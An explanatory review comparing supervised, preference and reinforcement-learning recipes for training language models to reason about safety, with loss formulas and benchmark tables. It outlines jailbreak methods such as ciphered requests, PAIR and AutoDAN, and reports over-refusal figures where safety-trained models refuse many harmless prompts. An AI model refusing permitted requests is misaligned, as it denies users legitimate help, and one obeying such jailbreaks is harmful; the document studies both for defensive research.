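# Supervised-Only and Reinforcement-Learning Recipes for Safety Reasoning, Compared

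## How supervised, preference and reinforcement training teach a model to reason about safety

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known early examples. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, see no obvious structural difference between these models and earlier chat models. Developers usually take a finished chat model and train it further, by imitation or reward, until it routinely produces a long chain of thought.

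A safety reasoning trace is the reasoning a model writes before its answer about whether and how to answer a request safely. The model might restate what the user wants, compare that with a rule about weapons or privacy, and decide on a full answer, a partial one or a refusal. Learning to reason does not by itself teach a model to do this. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on open training data for reasoning models, found that fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on reasoning examples weakened the safety training they already had. One of the resulting models, OpenThinker3-7B, had no safety data in its reasoning training and gave harmful responses to 55.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts.

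The hard cases are jailbreaks, which are prompts written or optimized to make a model answer a harmful request it should refuse. Some dictate the opening words of the reply, some forbid common refusal phrases, and some are found by automated search. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response, so lower is safer. Because test sets can contain thousands of prompts, researchers use a safety judge, which is a classifier or another language model, to decide whether each response is harmful.

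A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often using the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which contain alarming words but ask for nothing harmful. Safety training can increase over-refusal much more than it reduces harmful responses. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a direct-refusal baseline for the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B lowered harmful responses on HarmBench only from 38% to 33%, while raising over-refusal on XSTest from under 1% to 32%. Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics, coding or other tasks, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *Beyond SFT* (2025) links that loss to the quality and consistency of the training data.

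Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the least resource-intensive way to teach safety reasoning. It trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token. A supervised-only recipe consists of SFT on safety reasoning traces alone. Other recipes add a preference stage, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse responses, or an online reinforcement learning (RL) stage, in which the model samples its own responses and is updated using a reward for each one. Whether these added stages are worth the extra resources is an empirical question that dates back to the system that made safety reasoning training well known.

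### Deliberative alignment and its ablation

Before late 2024, safety training relied mostly on labelled examples. Developers collected prompts, attached acceptable answers or preference labels to them, and left the model to infer the rule behind the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, published on 20 December 2024, describes a more direct method, in which the company trained its o-series models on the text of its safety rules so that the models could cite and apply those rules in their reasoning.

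OpenAI began with a reasoning model that it had trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt, it put the relevant rules into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), sampled a chain of thought and an answer, and then deleted the rules from the example. A grading model with access to the rules filtered out poor examples. The remaining chains of thought refer to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so a model can reproduce them only if it has learned the rules. SFT on these examples therefore teaches the rules and how to use them at the same time. OpenAI then ran reinforcement learning with rewards from the same grading model, and neither stage used human-written answers.

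In OpenAI's published example, a user sends o1 a request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and tells it to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. The user is asking how to take payments on an adult website that the police cannot trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, refers to the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses. In wider tests, OpenAI found that o1 resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless prompts than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time.

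OpenAI tested each stage's contribution with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. It compared safety training in neither stage, in SFT only, in RL only, and in both. According to the paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints beside a Chinese translation, supervising the reasoning process provides a strong prior, or good starting habit, and reinforcement learning refines the reasoning from there. This finding does not show whether the refinement justified the compute it required, which was probably considerable, since OpenAI calls the second stage "high-compute" in the same introduction.

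OpenAI did not release its training prompts, traces or model weights, and outsiders also had no access to the starting point, a strong reasoning model with no safety training. They therefore could not repeat the four-way comparison or change it, for instance by giving the SFT-only model as much compute as the RL stage had used. Open groups had to rebuild the pipeline from substitutes. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), whose first version appeared three weeks before OpenAI's paper, had already applied prompting, SFT and RL to ordinary chat models, and it came with public code and data.

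*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes a typical reconstruction of OpenAI's procedure. A stronger reasoning model, the teacher, receives harmful prompts together with written policies and produces traces and answers. An open safety classifier from Meta's Llama Guard family filters these. A smaller student model then goes through SFT on what is left, then RL with rewards from the same classifier. The students ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike OpenAI's model, which learned from traces written by a copy of itself, these students learned from another model's traces, a difference that matters a good deal later on.

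*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) provides an open version of the four-way ablation for a model that takes images as well as text. It measured the share of safe responses under three jailbreak attacks. The original model averaged 43.9%, RL alone raised this to 81.6%, SFT alone to 90.2%, and the two together came close to 100%. Most of RL's shortfall came from one attack, where RL alone reached 59.5%, SFT alone 90.5% and the combination 97.0%. These results fit the reading that SFT produces most of the improvement and RL adds much of the rest, which is more modest than the paper's conclusion that both stages are indispensable. The model with both stages also received more training than either single-stage model, which may explain some of its lead.

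### Supervised fine-tuning

The differences between the methods are easiest to see on a single prompt. Suppose a developer has a model that usually complies with the encoded request about untraceable payments.

Let $q$ be the prompt and $y$ a complete response, including both the trace and the answer. A response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and assigns the next token the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$. Multiplying these probabilities along the sequence gives $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$, the probability of the whole response.

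For SFT, the developer needs one good response $y^*$ of length $T$. In this case it would be a trace that decodes the cipher, identifies the request as help with evading the police, and ends in a refusal. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of this trace, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training minimizes the average negative log-likelihood:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T}$$

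A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the model mostly where the written trace differs from what the model would have produced. Here that is probably just after decoding, where the model would normally start listing payment services but the trace turns to the policy.

This loss has no term for bad responses. The list of payment services becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to one and the good trace's probability rises. The loss also doesn't depend on what the model would generate on its own, since at every position it conditions on the written trace up to that point. If the model later starts a response in a way that no example does, SFT has given it no direct practice in recovering.

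The quality of the result therefore depends on the examples. In *SaRO*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the examples. They instructed it to rephrase the user's request, check it against safety policies, and reflect on and correct its own reasoning. They used the same instructions for harmful and ordinary requests, and combined about 2,500 safety examples with 8,000 general ones.

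### Direct Preference Optimization

A preference stage usually follows SFT and usually relies on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The developer now needs two responses to the encoded request: a preferred one, $y_w$, which ends in a refusal, and a rejected one, $y_l$, which decodes the message and then recommends a payment method. DPO also needs a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood when the stage began. The loss is

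$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each fraction measures how much more, or less, probable a response has become since the stage began. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change counts.

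At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the harmful response by 5, the difference in the brackets becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. As the gap widens, the gradient from that pair shrinks, and pairs that the model still ranks badly have more influence on training.

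However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability. If the refusal's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the harmful response's by 15, the loss would still be 0.31. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the safe example less likely, which SFT on that example cannot do.

The choice of pairs determines what a model can learn about reasoning. Mou and colleagues started from 580 harmful queries with answers that people had already labelled safe or unsafe. GPT-4o supplied reasoning for the safe answers, and a version of Qwen2.5-72B without safety training supplied it for the unsafe ones. To make finer-grained pairs, they split the unsafe reasoning into steps, had GPT-4o insert a safety reflection at different steps, and preferred the version with the earlier reflection. For the encoded request, a trace that stops right after decoding would be preferred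 to one that drafts the payment advice and then withdraws it, although both end in the same refusal.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

SFT and DPO usually train on a fixed set of responses. In online RL, the current model generates new responses to the prompt at each step and is updated according to their scores. Each sampled response is called a rollout. Most of the open experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the scores of others sampled for the same prompt. Because this group provides the baseline, GRPO does not need the separate value model that older RL methods train to predict how well a response will score.

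For the encoded request, let the model produce $G$ rollouts $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(G)}$, and let a safety judge give each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s + \delta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, $s$ its standard deviation, and $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take eight rollouts, of which two refuse and earn a reward of 1, while six give the payment advice and earn 0. The mean is $2/8 = 0.25$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each refusal gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43$, about +1.73, and each harmful response gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.43$, about −0.58. Across the group the advantages sum to zero. (Had all eight rollouts agreed, every advantage would have been zero and the reward would have taught the model nothing.)

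Training then maximizes a clipped objective, which Chen and colleagues set out in full. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$c^{(i)}_t = \min\left(\rho^{(i)}_t \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho^{(i)}_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

Let $C_i$ be the average of these contributions over all the tokens of rollout $i$. The objective is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_G}{G}\right]$$

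where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the groups sampled for them. The ratio $\rho^{(i)}_t$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $t$ of that rollout, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the rollout. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token in one of the refusals that had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time brings no further gain once it passes 0.12. A token in a harmful rollout that had a probability of 0.50 brings no further gain once it drops below 0.40. This keeps one small batch of samples from moving the model too far. Developers commonly subtract a penalty as well, proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model. Some add a bonus for variety among the responses.

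Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. If a harmful trace contains four sensible sentences and one disastrous one, all five receive the same penalty, and only repetition across many rollouts can separate the good sentences from the bad one. The reward often doesn't depend on the trace at all. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the successor to deliberative alignment that OpenAI used for GPT-5. In this method, the reward depends only on the prompt and the final response, so a muddled trace that ends in a good refusal earns the full reward.

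GRPO can reinforce only what the model already does some of the time, which is why developers usually run SFT first. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) keeps this stage light, with 1,000 harmful prompts, a low learning rate and few passes over the data. It accepts traces that are not perfectly safe as long as they contain useful reasoning for RL to amplify. Stopping early leaves the model's responses more varied. Even after a fuller SFT stage, the model often still produces some safe responses for RL to reinforce. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses per prompt from their fine-tuned students, many prompts that had produced a harmful response on a single try produced a safe one more than half the time.

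### The same eight rollouts under SFT and DPO

At the first update after sampling, all the ratios in GRPO's objective equal 1, so its gradient is that of a log-likelihood weighted by the advantages. Apart from the division by eight, this update is equivalent to SFT with a weight of +1.73 on each of the two refusals and −0.58 on each of the six harmful responses.

Standard SFT would train the model on the teacher's trace, with a weight of 1 on every token, and would not use these eight rollouts. The model would learn the same thing even if all eight had been safe. A developer could also discard the six failures and run SFT on the two refusals. The model would then learn to imitate those refusals but would learn nothing from the failures.

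DPO could use all eight responses. Two safe and six unsafe responses make twelve possible pairs, each ranking a refusal above a piece of advice, but the pairs add no information beyond the judge's eight verdicts. After some training, the model would no longer produce those particular failures, yet DPO would keep correcting them unless the developer sampled new responses. GRPO samples new rollouts throughout training.

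A finer reward lets GRPO distinguish between the two refusals in the same group, which the yes-or-no judge scored equally. Yuan and colleagues multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one refusal is curt and scores 0.3 for helpfulness, while the other explains itself and suggests lawful ways of taking payments, and scores 0.8. Both are fully safe, so their rewards are 0.3 and 0.8, and the six harmful responses still get 0. The advantages become about +0.60 for the curt refusal, +2.46 for the constructive one and −0.51 for each harmful response. Training therefore reinforces the constructive refusal more strongly, which matters for over-refusal, where the usefulness of a cautious answer depends on its tone and content.

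### What the experiments must separate

When a model with an RL stage is safer than a supervised-only one, the algorithm is one possible reason and the source of the training responses is another. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model as it is being trained; off-policy data come from any other source, such as a teacher or an earlier copy of the model. GRPO is on-policy or nearly so, while SFT on a teacher's traces is off-policy. A badly matched teacher can make the student much worse. Pathmanathan and Huang found that their 14-billion-parameter student lost 48 to 57% of its general performance after learning from the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. A supervised-only recipe may therefore lose to GRPO because its responses came from an unsuitable teacher.

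The methods also differ in their use of bad responses. SFT uses none, DPO uses one in every pair, and GRPO uses however many the model produces. If the benefit of RL comes from making bad responses less likely, DPO on well-chosen pairs should capture much of it with less compute. But if DPO on the model's own responses falls well short of GRPO, the benefit more likely comes from sampling fresh responses during training.

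The reward model may or may not add information that the supervised data lacked. In deliberative alignment, the same grading model filtered the SFT examples and supplied the RL reward, so the RL stage applied the same model's judgment of what is safe to new responses. When an open experiment takes its traces from a public dataset and its rewards from a separately trained classifier, the RL model also learns from the labels used to train the classifier. The content of the training signal can matter even when the algorithm stays the same. In a controlled test, Yuan and colleagues kept the architecture and the amount of safety training the same and replaced refusal-oriented training with their safe-completion version. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and stayed about level on openly malicious ones.

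A matched comparison holds prompts, starting model and compute equal so that only the training method differs. Even then, moving from SFT on a teacher's traces to GRPO changes which model writes the responses, whether training uses failures, and often the source of judgement. Separating these effects requires intermediate models. One would train by SFT on its own safe rollouts and another by DPO on its own safe and unsafe rollouts, with the same judge assessing these rollouts and the teacher's traces. The gap between the teacher-trained and self-trained SFT models then measures the effect of which model wrote the responses. The gap between the self-trained SFT model and the DPO model mostly reflects the use of unsafe responses. Any further gain from GRPO over the DPO model is the best available estimate of the value of sampling new responses during training.

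## Adding a preference stage to supervised safety reasoning

A developer who has run SFT on safety reasoning traces can add a preference stage with fairly little extra compute, since DPO works from a fixed set of pairs. Mou and colleagues measured their models after every stage and also trained a control without reasoning, so their results give some idea of how much the traces achieved and how much the pairs added.

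### Outcome pairs and reflection pairs

The researchers started from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, which had no chat or safety training. They ran three passes of SFT on GPT-4o's traces, then a round of DPO on outcome pairs, which contrast reasoning that ends in a safe answer with reasoning that ends in an unsafe one. A last round used reflection pairs, which are finer-grained and favour an earlier safety reflection. Both sets cover the same 580 queries from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with labelled answers, but the reflection set has 11,598 samples and the outcome set has 2,188. The researchers also mixed in ordinary helpfulness preferences to protect the models' general ability.

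The tests included 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and a larger set of jailbreaks derived from two automated attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. AutoDAN evolves a jailbreak text with a genetic algorithm. Mou and colleagues wrapped harmful queries in two ready-made PAIR templates and four AutoDAN ones, rather than running either attack against their own models. The safety judge, Llama Guard 2, evaluated only the final answers, not the reasoning traces.

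The table gives attack success rates for the three tests and over-refusal on XSTest, all in percent.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | AutoDAN | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| Safety SFT without traces | 39.82 | 62.24 | 76.84 | 14.57 |
| Safety SFT without traces, then DPO | 36.20 | 50.61 | 69.55 | 8.91 |
| SFT on traces | 23.35 | 47.33 | 35.23 | 7.83 |
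| SFT on traces, then outcome pairs | 17.35 | 33.09 | 33.43 | 6.74 |
| SFT on traces, then outcome and reflection pairs | 13.75 | 22.57 | 27.81 | 7.39 |
| **Qwen2-7B** | | | | |
| Safety SFT without traces | 32.20 | 51.75 | 58.77 | 9.57 |
| Safety SFT without traces, then DPO | 31.80 | 45.09 | 55.70 | 8.26 |
| SFT on traces | 27.20 | 33.69 | 43.88 | 3.70 |
| SFT on traces, then outcome pairs | 20.80 | 23.75 | 33.77 | 4.35 |
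| SFT on traces, then outcome and reflection pairs | 13.30 | 11.67 | 23.20 | 5.22 |

On Qwen2-7B, each round of DPO lowered attack success under PAIR by about ten points, from 43.88% to 33.77% and then 23.20%. Attack success under AutoDAN fell by a similar amount, to 11.67% in the final model. Over-refusal rose from 3.70% to 5.22%, or about four more refusals in a 250-prompt test. Mathematics and coding scores changed little between these stages.

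Llama-3-8B also improved greatly under AutoDAN, but under PAIR the outcome pairs lowered attack success by less than two points and the reflection pairs by less than six. Newer versions of both models show the same contrast. The two rounds of DPO cut attack success under PAIR from 27.01% to 10.65% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 38.97% to 37.12% on Llama-3.1-8B. Any single PAIR figure is weak evidence, because the test has only two PAIR templates and learning to resist one of them can shift a model's average by tens of points.

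The preference stage changed the traces as well as the scores. Mou and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces that Qwen2-7B wrote for 200 WildJailbreak prompts. After SFT, 110 of them contained a reflection or self-correction about safety. The outcome pairs raised this to 170 and the reflection pairs to 184. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the safety gains, since the average response on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, shrank from 483 to 428 tokens.

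A separate test supports the idea that the content of a trace affects the answer. The researchers gave base models harmful queries followed by traces from Llama-3-8B after SFT. The base models gave a harmful response every time without a trace, but on at most 20% of the WildJailbreak queries with one.

### How much comes from traces and how much from preferences

The base model is a poor reference point for judging how much each training stage improved safety. Base Qwen2-7B gave harmful responses to 40.18% of the PAIR prompts, slightly fewer than after SFT on traces. This is probably because a base model follows instructions poorly, including an attacker's. When Mou and colleagues fine-tuned it on general instructions alone, the rate rose to 87.92%.

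Safety SFT without traces is a fairer baseline because it uses the same mixture of general and safety prompts, with answers but no reasoning. Between this baseline and the final model, attack success on Qwen2-7B under PAIR falls from 58.77% to 23.20%. Adding traces accounts for 14.89 points of that drop, and the two rounds of DPO account for the other 20.68, or 58%. DPO's share is 55% under AutoDAN and 74% on WildJailbreak. For Llama-3-8B, its share is 15% under PAIR, 62% under AutoDAN and 37% on WildJailbreak.

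However, these shares depend on the order of the steps. If the developer adds DPO before traces, attack success under PAIR on Qwen2-7B falls only 3.07 points, from 58.77% to 55.70%. That is 9% of the total reduction, and the switch to traces and trace-based pairs accounts for the remaining 91%. Neither split is more correct, because DPO reduced attack success much more on this model when the pairs contained reasoning.

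The cleanest check on this interaction leaves out the reflection pairs, because the control has no counterpart to them. In five of the six combinations of model and test, outcome pairs with traces lowered attack success by more points than DPO without traces did. The exception is PAIR on Llama-3-8B, where outcome pairs with traces lowered it by 1.80 points and DPO without traces by 7.29. Plausibly, pairs of bare answers mostly teach a model which answer to an openly harmful question is better, while pairs of traces also teach it a way of examining requests that it can apply to disguised ones.

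In this experiment, training on reasoning traces instead of answers cut over-refusal by nearly half on Llama-3-8B and by more than half on Qwen2-7B. The later rounds of DPO made the models safer still and changed over-refusal by less than two points.

### Pairs from the model's own reasoning

The traces in Mou and colleagues' pairs came from other models. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead ran three rounds of DPO on pairs built from the current model's own reasoning and ratings. They measured resistance to two jailbreak methods on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, with scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.65 after SFT, then 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 after the three rounds, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct went from 0.74 to 0.76, 0.81 and 0.85. The second and third rounds also used new prompts, including jailbreaks. For the first round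 on Llama, Zhang and colleagues ran controls with equal numbers of training samples. More SFT on the model's selected traces lowered its score slightly, to 0.62, whereas DPO on whole traces raised it to 0.67 and DPO on individual reasoning steps raised it to 0.70. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the rejected traces that it did not learn from more SFT. Fresh pairs mattered even more. A model trained in a single round on data from all the prompts reached only 0.73, compared with 0.88 after three rounds.

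In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) also took their preference pairs from a model that had already learned to reason about safety. They sampled several responses to each prompt and had a judge score the harmfulness of the reasoning trace, the answer and the whole response. When they examined successful jailbreaks, the trace and answer disagreed in about 15% of cases, with sound reasoning leading to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning to a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the whole response as one unit, so it cannot focus the correction on the part that went wrong.

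Their version computes a separate DPO loss for each part. Let $d_r$ be the difference in harmfulness between the two traces in a pair, and $d_a$ the difference between the two answers. The loss for the pair is

$$L = \frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}\,L_{\text{trace}} + \frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

If the traces differ by one point and the answers by three, the answer gets three quarters of the weight. Across 20 jailbreak methods, the preference stage lowered the average attack success rate from 5.42% to 0.81% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.57% to 3.41% on Llama-2-7B. The rate also ended below 1% on Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Ordinary DPO was less dependable, and its Llama-2-7B model averaged 9.11%. That was worse than SFT on safety traces alone, mostly because the model gave harmful responses to 26% of the multilingual prompts.

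The learning rate also strongly affects the results. On Llama-3.2-3B, Hu and colleagues got an attack success rate of 0.58% at their chosen learning rate. At a twentieth of that rate, the preference stage had almost no effect. At five times that rate, attack success rose to 6.93%, and accuracy on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU fell from 48.5% to 26.1%, close to guessing. A weak result from a DPO control, such as the one on Qwen2-7B without traces, may therefore partly reflect poor tuning.

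### Contrastive pivot optimization

Some preference methods target individual reasoning steps instead of comparing whole responses. In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model in which every reasoning step ends with a label marking it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. A separate guard model helps to assign the labels. Contrastive pivot optimization (CPO) adds a term to the SFT loss that trains the model to predict these labels correctly.

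Let $a$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label at the end of a step, and $b$ the probability it gives to the opposite label. The added term for that step is

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma(\log a - \log b) = -\log\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The loss is about 0.41 when $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.3, and drops to about 0.05 when $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.05. It has the same form as the loss of an ordinary two-way classifier. CPO has no reference model and no rejected response, so it teaches a model to assess its own reasoning but doesn't directly lower the probability of a bad answer, whereas DPO can.

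*Beyond SFT* compares SFT and CPO on the same dataset, R2D-R1, which comes from Zhu and colleagues' method. The main safety test was AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. A reward model scores the responses from 0 to 1, with higher scores safer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.37 before safety training, 0.56 after SFT and 0.59 with CPO. Qwen3-8B started at 0.73 and reached 0.75 with SFT and 0.79 with CPO. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, CPO made no difference to the DeepSeek model but raised Qwen3-8B from 0.43 to 0.55. A model that refused more requests of every kind would also score higher on AIR-Bench, and *Beyond SFT* includes no over-refusal test to rule this out.

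Zhu and colleagues found larger benefits in their own ablation of seven models and three jailbreak methods. CPO lowered attack success in 17 of the 21 combinations, made no difference in three and raised it by one point in the last. The effect varied widely. CPO cut attack success under PAIR from 27% to 4% for the older chat model Vicuna-7B. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, it lowered attack success by one to five points, consistent with the small gain on AttaQ. Each test had only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be noise.

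These results provide little evidence about DPO on pairs of traces. CPO's signal covers one token per reasoning step, and much of what the model could learn from that token is already in the supervised data, because SFT also trains the model to reproduce the correct label. A small gain over SFT is therefore roughly what one would expect.

### Traces and preferences on similar data

In most of these experiments, the preference stage follows SFT and adds to the total training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead compared safety reasoning traces and preference training separately. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on safety reasoning traces (called reasoning-augmented SFT), and preference training without traces. The learning rate, batch size and number of passes were the same for all three.

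For preferences they used Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which combines imitation and comparison in a single stage. Let $p(y)$ be the model's average probability per token for response $y$ (strictly, the geometric mean), and let $o(y) = p(y)/(1-p(y))$ be the corresponding odds. With $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{o(y_w)}{o(y_l)}\right)$$

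The first term is the usual SFT loss on the preferred response. The second, which Nguyen and colleagues weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$, shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no reference model, and its SFT term discourages the model from lowering the preferred response's probability.

The next table shows attack success and over-refusal in percent.

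| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| SFT on traces | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | |
| SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| SFT on traces | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| SFT on traces | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
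| ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

On WildJailbreak, ORPO beat SFT on traces by 18 to 35 points, far more than the sampling error of about two points. The gap on StrongREJECT was smaller, and negligible for Qwen3-8B. SFT on traces led to less over-refusal than ordinary SFT on all three models, but it was clearly better than ORPO only on Gemma-2-9B, since the confidence intervals for the other two models overlap.

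This is nearly the reverse of what Mou and colleagues found on Qwen2-7B, where preferences without traces did little and traces did much more. The difference may be partly due to the data, which Nguyen and colleagues could not fully match between SFT and ORPO. Both SFT versions used 16,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it from the original BeaverTails data. This set appears to contain no Alpaca prompts. If so, safety data made up all of ORPO's training set but only a fifth of SFT's, and that alone could produce both fewer harmful responses and a tendency to refuse harmless requests.

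The over-refusal measurements are also somewhat unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. That is too few to explain the gap between 0.8% and 31.6%, but it is a reason to be cautious about the smaller differences on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

They also computed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. In all three model families, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT on traces. Reasoning traces thus seem to change how a model arrives at a refusal in a way that preferences between bare answers do not. Traces and preferences might therefore complement each other, although similarity between directions is weak evidence about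 how a model trained on both would behave.

A full comparison would include four versions of each model, with and without reasoning traces and with and without preference training. Nguyen and colleagues did not train the version with both, which would have required reasoning for the rejected, unsafe responses. Well-aligned models often refuse to write such reasoning, but Mou and colleagues got it from a model without safety training, and Hu and colleagues sampled it from the model they were training. Hu and colleagues started from the same supervised dataset that Nguyen and colleagues later used, but their work does not substitute for the missing version because their preference stage came after SFT and used new adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak.

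Without that fourth version, we can't tell from this study whether preferences still help once a model reasons, or whether the two ingredients mostly correct the same failures. The answer matters most for Gemma-2-9B. Trained on traces alone, it refused almost no harmless requests but complied with 38.6% of the disguised harmful ones. ORPO cut that compliance to 3.4% but made the model refuse nearly a third of the harmless requests. Training on preferences between traces might keep both advantages, or it might make the model as over-cautious as ORPO did.

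## Adding GRPO after supervised training, with prompts and compute matched

GRPO takes more compute than DPO because the model has to write new responses throughout training. A fair test of whether the extra compute is worthwhile would give SFT and DPO the same prompts and starting model as GRPO, and a similar amount of training. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, which came out in July 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS later that year, comes closer to this than most experiments. Its recipe, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), ends in a GRPO stage, and the paper compares it with SFT, DPO and a version of RL without reasoning.

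### Four methods on the same 2,000 prompts

SFT, DPO and GRPO all started from the same copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, after a light SFT warm-up. For the warm-up, the researchers sampled four DeepSeek-R1 traces for each of 1,000 harmful prompts. They removed empty traces, which left about 3,600, but did not filter the rest for safety. The warm-up made the model slightly safer and much less likely to refuse harmless requests.

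The main stage used 2,000 new prompts, both harmful and harmless. The harmful ones came from two public datasets and from rainbow teaming, an automated search for prompts that a particular model handles badly. The researchers ran this search against the warmed-up model, covering ten kinds of risk and twelve styles of attack, such as slang, role play and computer code. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary requests, and the other half came from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that sound toxic but are harmless.

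The SFT model trained on eight R1 traces per prompt. For DPO, the researchers ranked eight responses per prompt by reward, formed four pairs from them, and added an SFT term for the preferred response in each pair. The GRPO model generated eight rollouts per prompt. A fourth model, trained by RL without reasoning, had the same rewards and settings as the GRPO model, but its warm-up examples and rollouts contained only answers.

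Each method therefore used 16,000 responses per pass over the prompts, or 48,000 over three passes. GRPO's responses were new in every pass, while SFT repeated the same 16,000. This count also leaves out the compute used to generate the responses. The small student generates them during GRPO training, whereas the much larger R1 generated the SFT responses beforehand. The researchers' summary of the project, Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS*, accordingly describes the compute as similar rather than equal.

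SFT and DPO used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, ten times the rate used in the warm-up, and GRPO used $10^{-6}$. RL normally needs a much lower rate than SFT, so the gap is not a flaw in itself, but it means each method's result depends on how well the researchers tuned that method.

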